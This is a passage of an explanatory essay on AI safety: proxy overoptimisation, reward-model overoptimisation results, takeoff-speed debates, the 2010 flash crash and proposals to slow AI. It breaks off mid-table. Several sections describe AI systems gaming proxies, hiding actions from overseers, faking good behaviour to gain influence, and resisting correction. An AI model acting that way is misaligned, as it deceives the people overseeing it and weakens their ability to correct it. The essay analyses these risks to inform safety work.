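In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has L attributes that the human values, each measured by a number. Increasing any attribute while holding the others fixed raises true value but also uses more resources. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The human can't list everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. It then changes the world step by step, staying within the resource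 limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about the path the robot takes.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising only revenue and engagement puts those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

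Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above it. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum. They call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not even be bad.

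Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is as bad as anyone cares to imagine:

- The proxy omits at least one valued attribute, and nobody changes the proxy.
- Value and cost are continuous and rise with every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if it has none.
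- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than any given level. (Formally, for every level u, the affordable states worth at least u form a compact set, ignoring the floors.)
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

If all these conditions hold, true value eventually falls below any level u, although a lower u may require a lower floor. The fourth condition is also necessary, because without it someone could construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while true value keeps returning to a decent level. The condition holds, for example, if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of another unit never gets close to zero, and the value each extra unit of an attribute adds relative to its cost falls steadily towards zero.

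### Twelve units

In a made-up example of the mechanism, three attributes share 12 units of resources. True value is the product of the three, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. Each attribute starts with 4 units, the division that maximizes true value.

| First | Second | Third | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 60.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
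| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 11 | 30.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Anyone who watches only the proxy sees it rise by 1 at each step. True value falls by a larger amount each time (3.25, 10.75, 19.75 and 30.25) because the third attribute matters more as it runs out. If people can stop the process but can't reverse it, a review after the first step can prevent 95% of the loss, while a review after the last step can prevent none of it.

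Suppose reviews happen once a month. A system that takes a month over each step loses 5% of the value before anyone stops it, while one that takes all four steps within the month loses all of it. Both have the same faulty objective, and their losses differ only because one moves faster relative to the people checking it.

Value in this example can't fall below zero, so the example illustrates the result about floors but not the one about unlimited losses. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth thinks it is a weakness of the main theorem that its compactness condition excludes every measure of value with a lowest possible level, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

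Neth also shows that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee harm. For example, a world's value might be happiness plus beauty, where neither can fall below zero and each gets rapidly harder to increase as it grows. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. This makes the world worse if it started with 3 of each, but slightly better if it started with 2 of each, because beauty could then fall by only 2.

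Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are now. The 12-unit example meets this condition because any division that gives the third attribute nothing is worth zero.

I find this the more useful test, because people can apply it to a particular objective without knowing the exact shape of human values. It also excludes some trivial omissions, such as paper clips. If they disappeared but enough else improved, the world would be no worse than today, so leaving them out of an objective does not by itself meet the condition. But the result is still about where optimisation ends and, as Neth says, doesn't show how long that takes.

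### Two remedies, and what speed has to do with them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to limit the robot's impact. The robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and its proxy is the true value function with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the third attribute in the 12-unit example stays at 4, the robot can only divide the other 8 units, so it might improve a division of 2, 6 and 4 (worth 48) to 4, 4 and 4. But it is difficult to hold constant a large number of things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to solve reliably.

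The other remedy is to let people update the proxy. At regular intervals they check the state of the world, then give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes resources from omitted attributes only to spend them on the ones it is optimising.

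People should then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value added by a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. Near the starting point, improving this proxy improves the world. Farther away, the sensitivities change and people need a new proxy. If the robot changes the world at a rate below ε and people review it every δ units of time, the world can change by at most εδ between reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world keeps improving as long as this change stays within the region where the current proxy works. They interpret this as requiring that the robot not alter the world faster than people can respond.

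The 12-unit example shows what happens otherwise. This time the attributes start at 2, 2 and 8, worth 32. Adding a unit to either of the first two would raise the value by 16, and adding one to the third would raise it by only 4, so a proxy that counts the first two is the right choice. The robot moves to 3, 3 and 6 (worth 54) and then to 4, 4 and 4 (worth 64), where people should stop it. If it goes all the way before the next review, it ends at 6, 6 and 0, worth 0. This happens because the proxy, though correct when people chose it, went out of date before they looked again.

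This puts Wiener's warning into mathematical form. The condition depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the time between reviews, so halving either allows the same margin for error. Slowing the robot and reviewing it more often are therefore both ways to meet the condition. Both require the robot to let people change its objective, and Bostrom's argument about convergent goals gives some reason to doubt that it would.

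Neth's more basic objection is that to choose the most sensitive attributes, people must be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true value, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests optimising the best proxy available, stopping when things start to get worse, and looking for a better one. People would then only need to judge whether the world is improving. Even that can be hard if the harm appears late, as it did for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, or if something else caused the decline.

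### What happens in language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Its score is a proxy for their real preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model optimises such a score increasingly hard.

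Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that the proxy gives its answers higher scores.

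They measured optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, their formulas for the gold score R are:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on runs up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted well.

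Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's. This goes against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a proxy more, though the main comparison covered only two model sizes.

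The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxy is not just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If it were, stronger selection would partly favour answers with lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy. The errors must behave differently, for example by being worse among the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models and a stand-in for human judgement, so the exact curves may not apply to later systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general problem in newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era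 of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. This suggests that updating the proxy helps, but only to a limited extent.

This rise and fall doesn't always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues that also found conditions for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly. Errors do harm when they favor the behavior that optimisation selects. In one case, a change to a prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

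Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the safe value of K therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

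They tested the part of the rule about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). √(log M) fitted the peak gold scores closely and far better than M or √M, although log M did about as well for the smallest proxy. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

If this holds more widely, human feedback won't keep up with stronger optimisation unless the amount of feedback grows enormously. But the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others and that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. Feedback on the answers a system is starting to favour could be much more useful, but Aouad and colleagues leave that for later work.

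### Proxies that leave nothing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about omissions, like Yudkowsky's example of boredom in "Value Is Fragile". Neth points out that a proxy can be crude without omitting anything. If true value is a weighted sum of two attributes and nobody knows the weights, people might use the unweighted sum as a proxy. They might also measure something they don't value because it usually accompanies something they do value.

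Cross and colleagues studied this wider problem by asking which faulty objectives could pass a test before release. In their simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and people give each one a value from 0 to 1. The agent gives each state its own value on the same scale, and the test limits the share of states on which its values may differ from people's. After release, the agent makes the states it values highly more likely, and this effect grows with its optimising power.

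They call the agent's values η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up no higher than η as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the initial probabilities and whatever method of optimisation the agent uses. They call the values catastrophic, without the η, if human value falls to its lowest possible level.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. Under these assumptions, catastrophic values can pass the test if and only if it allows disagreement about at least one state. The short proof copies the human values for every state except the worst, which gets a perfect score of 1. An agent with these values agrees with people about every other state but will steer towards the worst one.

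Theorem 4.2 gives a more favourable result. It covers people who assign at least three different values to states, some of which may be perfect. Catastrophic values must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other state, because otherwise some methods of optimisation could lead to a perfect state. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, a test that allows disagreement on less than 10.1% of states excludes all catastrophic values. It may still let through values that cause harm with some methods of optimisation.

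Cross and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings but prefers the crash. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and under Theorem 4.1 the test would have to check every one.

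Cross and colleagues reply directly to Neth with another theorem, about agents that value all the same attributes as people but trade them off differently. It concerns the states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If people value any of these states at η or less, some agent of this kind has η-catastrophic values. In their example, a restaurant agent that cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

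The 12-unit example shows how this can happen and how it can be avoided. If the proxy is a weighted sum that counts the first two attributes at 10 points a unit and the third at 9, the third attribute ends at zero, even though the proxy omits nothing and its weights are nearly equal. This is because each unit earns more points when it goes to either of the other two attributes. If the proxy is instead a product in which the attributes have powers of 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the system settles at 4.4, 4 and 3.6. The true value there is 63.36, a loss of only 1%. The weights are slightly wrong in both cases, but the product does much better because it makes an attribute more valuable as it becomes scarce.

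Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, and they say some of their constructions are unnatural. Estimating the likelihood requires knowing which values training tends to produce. Assuming that it favors simple ones isn't enough, because which values count as simple depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Aouad and colleagues mention a different model, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which optimizing over a large range of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

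*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that a stricter test, requiring the two sets of values to be close in every state, would exclude the worst cases. If the values never differ by more than 0.05, the agent's favorite state can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one for people. But according to the companion piece, probably no one could guarantee this, because a large error in one small part of the world would violate the requirement.

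The results also hold only in the limit of unbounded optimisation. One of the paper's formulas multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(kg), where k is optimising power and g is the value the agent places on that setting, and then rescales the total to 1. If all four settings in the railway example start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% at 1, 70% at 10 and over 99% at 50. A weak optimiser with catastrophic values is therefore only slightly more likely to cause a crash than a random choice of setting. Nobody knows what k would be for a real AI system or how quickly it would grow, so the theorems don't show when the danger would begin.

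### Limiting the pressure

Cross and colleagues suggest designing systems that optimise less hard, instead of relying only on training before release. One such design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. It picks an action at random from the top fraction q, ranked by proxy score, whereas a maximiser takes the action with the highest score.

If an AI can choose among a million plans and the one with the highest proxy score would be a disaster, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q set to 1% picks at random from the top 10,000, so its chance of picking that plan is 1 in 10,000. In general, it makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as a purely random choice would. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can't make a rare answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

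A quantilizer loses some performance because it usually passes over the best plan, even when the proxy is right. It also gives little protection if disasters are common. With q at 50%, the quantilizer in the railway example would pick the best setting half the time and the crash the other half.

Repetition weakens the protection too. If every choice carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 choices is about 63%. A system that makes one choice a day takes 27 years to make 10,000 choices, while a system that makes one every second takes less than three hours.

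## 2018 to 2024: will there be time to correct mistakes?

The calculation about 10,000 choices assumes that nobody steps in when an early choice goes wrong. But people have made most technologies safer by releasing something imperfect, noticing its faults and repairing them. If advanced AI can be corrected this way, a wrong objective is a nuisance, but it is fatal if the damage becomes permanent before anyone can finish the repair. The basic case for treating pace as the main danger is that the outcome depends heavily on how much time people will have to make repairs.

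### A "slow" takeoff can last only a few years

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before output first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate today, doubling takes about 23 years.

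A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still happen very quickly. Suppose the economy grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, then by 100% in the fifth. Output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though growth goes from fairly ordinary to 100% a year within five years. If growth had stayed at 3% for those four years and then jumped to 100%, the takeoff would have counted as fast.

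AI Impacts looked for times in history when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years, although any figure for output in 4000 BC is a rough guess.

Christiano expected gradual change mainly because he thought that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that also transforms the world, almost as quickly. For example, very powerful AI might raise growth to 50% a year, probably years before incredibly powerful AI raised it to 100%. On this view, superintelligence arrives in a world that AI has already changed enormously. People would have some time to try out approaches to safety and governments would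 have some time to react, but Christiano warned that they could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

Yudkowsky had used the leap from chimpanzees to humans as evidence for sudden change. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness people want from AI. A trait that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, but AI developers are constantly trying to make their systems more useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

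Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a 2021 discussion, the transcript of which he and Christiano published. He accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which an hour before it sustained a chain reaction was almost able to do so but was of little use as a source of power. He also thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans showed that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

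Yudkowsky's most worrying example was about concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise catch it, but an AI that could hide everything would not. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, with no milder incident beforehand. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from showing up much in world output. It makes little difference whether an AI designs a vaccine in an hour or a day if approval takes months. He thought growth could stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

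These examples show that effects can jump when the underlying technology doesn't, but not that they will. They are a stronger objection to Christiano's use of economic growth as the measure, since people could lose control of AI before growth accelerated at all. Christiano wasn't certain himself, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

The difference also matters less than the labels suggest. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson's prediction depended heavily on how much computing power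 it would take to train an AI that could do all human jobs. When he assumed 100,000 times less than his central guess, he gave a 40% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than a year.

Expectations about takeoff affect what preparation is worth doing. Astral Codex Ten notes that if one team suddenly builds an AI far ahead of all others, that team controls the whole process and can act without persuading any government. Most of the work must then go into getting the technical details right beforehand. If change is slower, it's more useful to build the ability to influence governments and companies while it happens. But *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's argument about evolution, says that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts, so settling the dispute might change safety work relatively little.

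### How slow progress can end badly

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave reasons to doubt that existing institutions could cope with a slow takeoff, as some readers had assumed. Christiano thought AI would make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure over short periods, while helping less with everything else. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

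The gap between the measure and the aim would grow in many institutions at once. A police force trying to reduce complaints and make people feel safer could start by preventing crime, but with more powerful tools it might get better results on both measures by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors could own shares in increasingly profitable companies and spend the money on trying to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking the spending was working.

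Christiano expected people to notice some of this and improve the measures, which would work for a while. But as the systems grew more complex, improving the measures would become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People would have to automate that job as well, and the automated version would need an easily measured target of its own. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

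A slower pace doesn't solve this by itself. In the earlier example with 12 units, someone who sees only the proxy will approve every step, including the last and most destructive one, whether the steps are a week or a year apart. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about regular reviews depends on reviewers being able to tell what has happened to the things the proxy omits, and Christiano worries that optimisation would gradually take that ability away.

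Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper", and described a more violent one that could follow it. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for some other purpose has a good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. He didn't know how often training would produce systems like this. Developers improve AI systems in small steps, so the systems might become roughly trustworthy before they were clever enough to fake being so. If influence-seeking systems did become common, though, tests for good behaviour could reward the ones that were best at looking good.

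Such systems would cooperate as long as people could recover from a failure. In a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, some might stop cooperating, which would make the crisis worse and cause others to fail too. People might not get to learn from smaller versions of this. Christiano pointed out that if people dealt well with minor failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive response.

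The essay is a strong argument that slow progress is not enough, but it is not a strong argument against slow progress. Christiano thought these problems would be worse if progress was fast, and wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years". Several years is a short time to redesign a police force or a legislature. Over several decades, people might invent better ways to check on institutions, much as they developed auditing to check on companies' accounts. Later arguments about gradual disempowerment address whether that would be enough.

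### The argument from speed, premise by premise

In 2024, AI Impacts published the argument from loss of control through speed in four premises:

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
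4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

"Speed" in the first premise can mean any of the several things explained in the opening section. The second premise covers ordinary ways of staying safe, such as foreseeing a problem, noticing it while it is small, and understanding a situation before responding.

A driver in fog can see 40 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 30 metres a second (about 108 km/h), the car travels 45 metres before the driver reacts, so it will hit a stationary obstacle even if its brakes could stop it instantly. At 20 metres a second, it travels only 30 metres before the driver reacts, and good enough brakes would prevent the crash. Better brakes, which correspond to a better off switch for an AI system, make no difference at the higher speed, but slowing down, seeing further or reacting sooner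 would help.

The last premise depends on the systems' objectives. As with Wiener's machine, systems that nobody can stop will not necessarily do harm if their purpose is right, although people who value having a say for its own sake would still lose it. The argument supports the conclusion that the future will be bad only if there is a reason to expect the systems to choose badly, and the most obvious reason is a wrong objective.

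The most important of the five objections AI Impacts lists is that AI would also speed up the work of detecting and responding to danger. If AI made everything ten times faster, harm and remedy would both arrive in a tenth of the time, and the remedy would be no more likely to come too late. The problem arises when any step in the response stays at human speed. In this made-up example, a fault will cause permanent harm unless people repair it first.

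| | Without AI | AI speeds up everything except the decision | AI makes the decision too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until harm is permanent** | 100 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Detecting the fault** | 30 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| **Deciding what to do** | 20 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| **Repairing it** | 10 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total response** | 60 days | 24 days | 6 days |

Detection and repair are both ten times faster in the middle column, but the response comes two weeks too late because a committee still takes 20 days to decide. Automating the decision too fixes this. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that automated oversight, despite its own risks, may become necessary when harm spreads across more people and institutions than manual checks can cover. But safety then depends on what the automated overseer is optimising. Christiano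 had the same concern about automated defences against influence-seeking systems, since the training that produces the defences could make them seek influence too. So the objection weakens the argument from speed, but partly by turning it into an argument about objectives.

Another objection is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. For most of history, nobody directed civilisation as a whole, and farmers, doctors and shopkeepers corrected countless mistakes without a plan for the species. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a central authority must approve every change, but scattered correction still takes time. A shopkeeper has to notice that the goods are bad before dropping a supplier, and this kind of correction can fail just as a government can when events move too fast. Past survival is also weaker evidence about a world in which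 capable AI systems do some of the steering themselves.

Another objection is that it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. The argument also seems to apply to many inventions that turned out fine, and it includes no threshold speed for concern. AI Impacts adds that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone who predicts it should face a high burden of proof. The third premise is only that events "could" become fast enough, which is a reason to look for evidence about pace but does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

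### What people can learn from a warning

Carlsmith's six-step argument of 2021 shows where such evidence might come from. In the fourth step, AI systems with faulty objectives seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the fifth, the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power. People can still correct course between these two steps, and smaller incidents might alert them earlier.

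Carlsmith calls incidents like these warning shots. He notes that if highly capable systems that understand how to gain power arrive soon after the first serious warning shots, people will have less time to apply what they learn to research and policy. He finds this a worrying feature of rapid progress, although his overall argument relies on it less than Bostrom's did. Whenever the warnings come, they would be far more useful if followed by ten years of slow progress than by six months of rapid progress.

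Carlsmith also argues that an AI accident could be harder to clean up than a nuclear one, because a capable AI system seeking power would try to spread and to outwit the people containing it, which radioactive material doesn't do. Repairs like those that worked after plane crashes and reactor accidents, where investigators could study wreckage that stayed in place, might therefore take longer or fail after an AI accident.

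### The flash crash of 2010

In the US stock market, automated trading has moved too fast for people to intervene. On May 6, 2010, share prices were already down more than 4% from the previous day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary.

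At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose value depends on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

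High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the price fell by about 3%. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy sank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

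An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange's computer wouldn't match them. Buyers came back, and the price started to recover when trading resumed. The fall from 2:41 had taken about four and a half minutes, hardly enough time for a person to work out what was going on.

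People did try to step in when the trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems shut off automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Some shares then had almost no buyers and sold for as little as a penny, while others had almost no sellers and sold for as much as $100,000. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading had helped, but these separate pauses made things worse because so many firms withdrew at once.

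The crash also involved a poor objective. The fund's program used volume to judge how much selling the market could absorb, and did not take price into account. Volume was a reasonable proxy on a quiet day, but it failed when computers were passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program sold more when buyers were scarce. A program that stopped when prices fell sharply might have avoided much of the trouble without selling any more slowly. A slower sale under the same faulty rule would have given people time to notice the problem. The exchange thought the regulators made too much of this one sale, which was only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume.

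The crash on May 6 did not require any machine to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading that day with the three previous days and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. This behaviour was harmless in an ordinary market but became dangerous in one under stress. Together, the high-frequency traders and the slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

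The damage was mostly reversible. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where they had been. People took much longer to learn from the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, preliminary findings appeared 12 days after it and the full findings after almost five months. On June 10, the SEC approved a new safeguard for the largest shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. Five weeks is quick for a regulator, and it was soon enough because there wasn't another crash in the meantime. People might not get a second chance with an AI system that resisted correction or did irreversible damage.

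### Collingridge's dilemma

The SEC could act in five weeks because the fault was obvious and the remedy was cheap. Often neither is true. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology early on but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* applies this argument to AI.

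According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the two requirements are that people know which changes would reduce a risk and what else those changes would do, and that they have the technical skill, legal authority and political support to make them. The conditions that meet one requirement often work against the other. Lawyers use a related term, the "pacing problem", for legal institutions' difficulty in keeping up with technology. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), this problem makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, and many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

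A slower rollout helps with only some versions of this dilemma. Suppose an AI system becomes too entrenched to withdraw once 500 million people rely on it, and it causes a harm that shows up three years after release. If it gains those users in two years, people learn of the harm too late. If it takes six years, they have three years left to act. But suppose the harm appears only when a billion people use the system, perhaps because it comes from interactions among their systems. Slower growth then delays both entrenchment and discovery, so people still learn of the harm too late. Testing that uncovers the harm before mass use would help in both cases.

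Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list remedies from his work that people often overlook, including keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure, because people can replace a small unit without disrupting everything else. A hospital that kept a second way of scheduling operations, for example, could switch off a faulty AI scheduler the day it found the fault, however quickly it had introduced the system.

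## 2022 to 2023: the first serious proposals to slow down

Collingridge's remedies make a technology easier to change once people depend on it. People can also gain time by developing it more slowly, but until about 2022 few of those most worried about misaligned AI argued for that. Most tried to work out how to give an AI system the right objective before somebody else built one with the wrong objective. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quoted Yudkowsky's reason, which was that graphics chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, so if the leading developers held back, others would be able to build the same thing a few years later.

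Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, thought her colleagues were applying a double standard. They had spent about fifteen years on the very ambitious project of trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI as hopeless because it would mean persuading a lot of people. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI were probably worthwhile, and she was more certain that people should at least think about it. Slowing AI could mean cutting funding, moving researchers to less dangerous kinds of AI, or halting one kind of work until people were confident it was safe.

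A common objection was that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Grace listed many that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence that valuable technologies aren't inevitable, though few of them would have given one country power over the rest, as advanced AI might.

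Others worried that regulators wouldn't understand AI. Grace replied that badly informed rules often slow things down, usually by accident. That answer is enough if the only goal is to slow AI down, but a clumsy rule could also delay safety research. Some feared making enemies of AI researchers. She pointed out that the median researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity, so many might welcome some caution. She thought that even a delay of a year or two could still matter a great deal, because safety work would continue, governments would change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020.

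Grace thought one group of objections could go either way. Some people argued that fast progress now might be safer, because it would be smoother or because safety research goes better with more advanced systems to study.

### Is it really an arms race?

She looked most closely at the objection that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. Grace changed the game by adding a chance that building destroys everyone. In her version, building uses up 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units if the world survives. Each side loses 10 units if the world is destroyed. If the chance of destruction is 50% whenever anyone builds, one side's average results are as follows.

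| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
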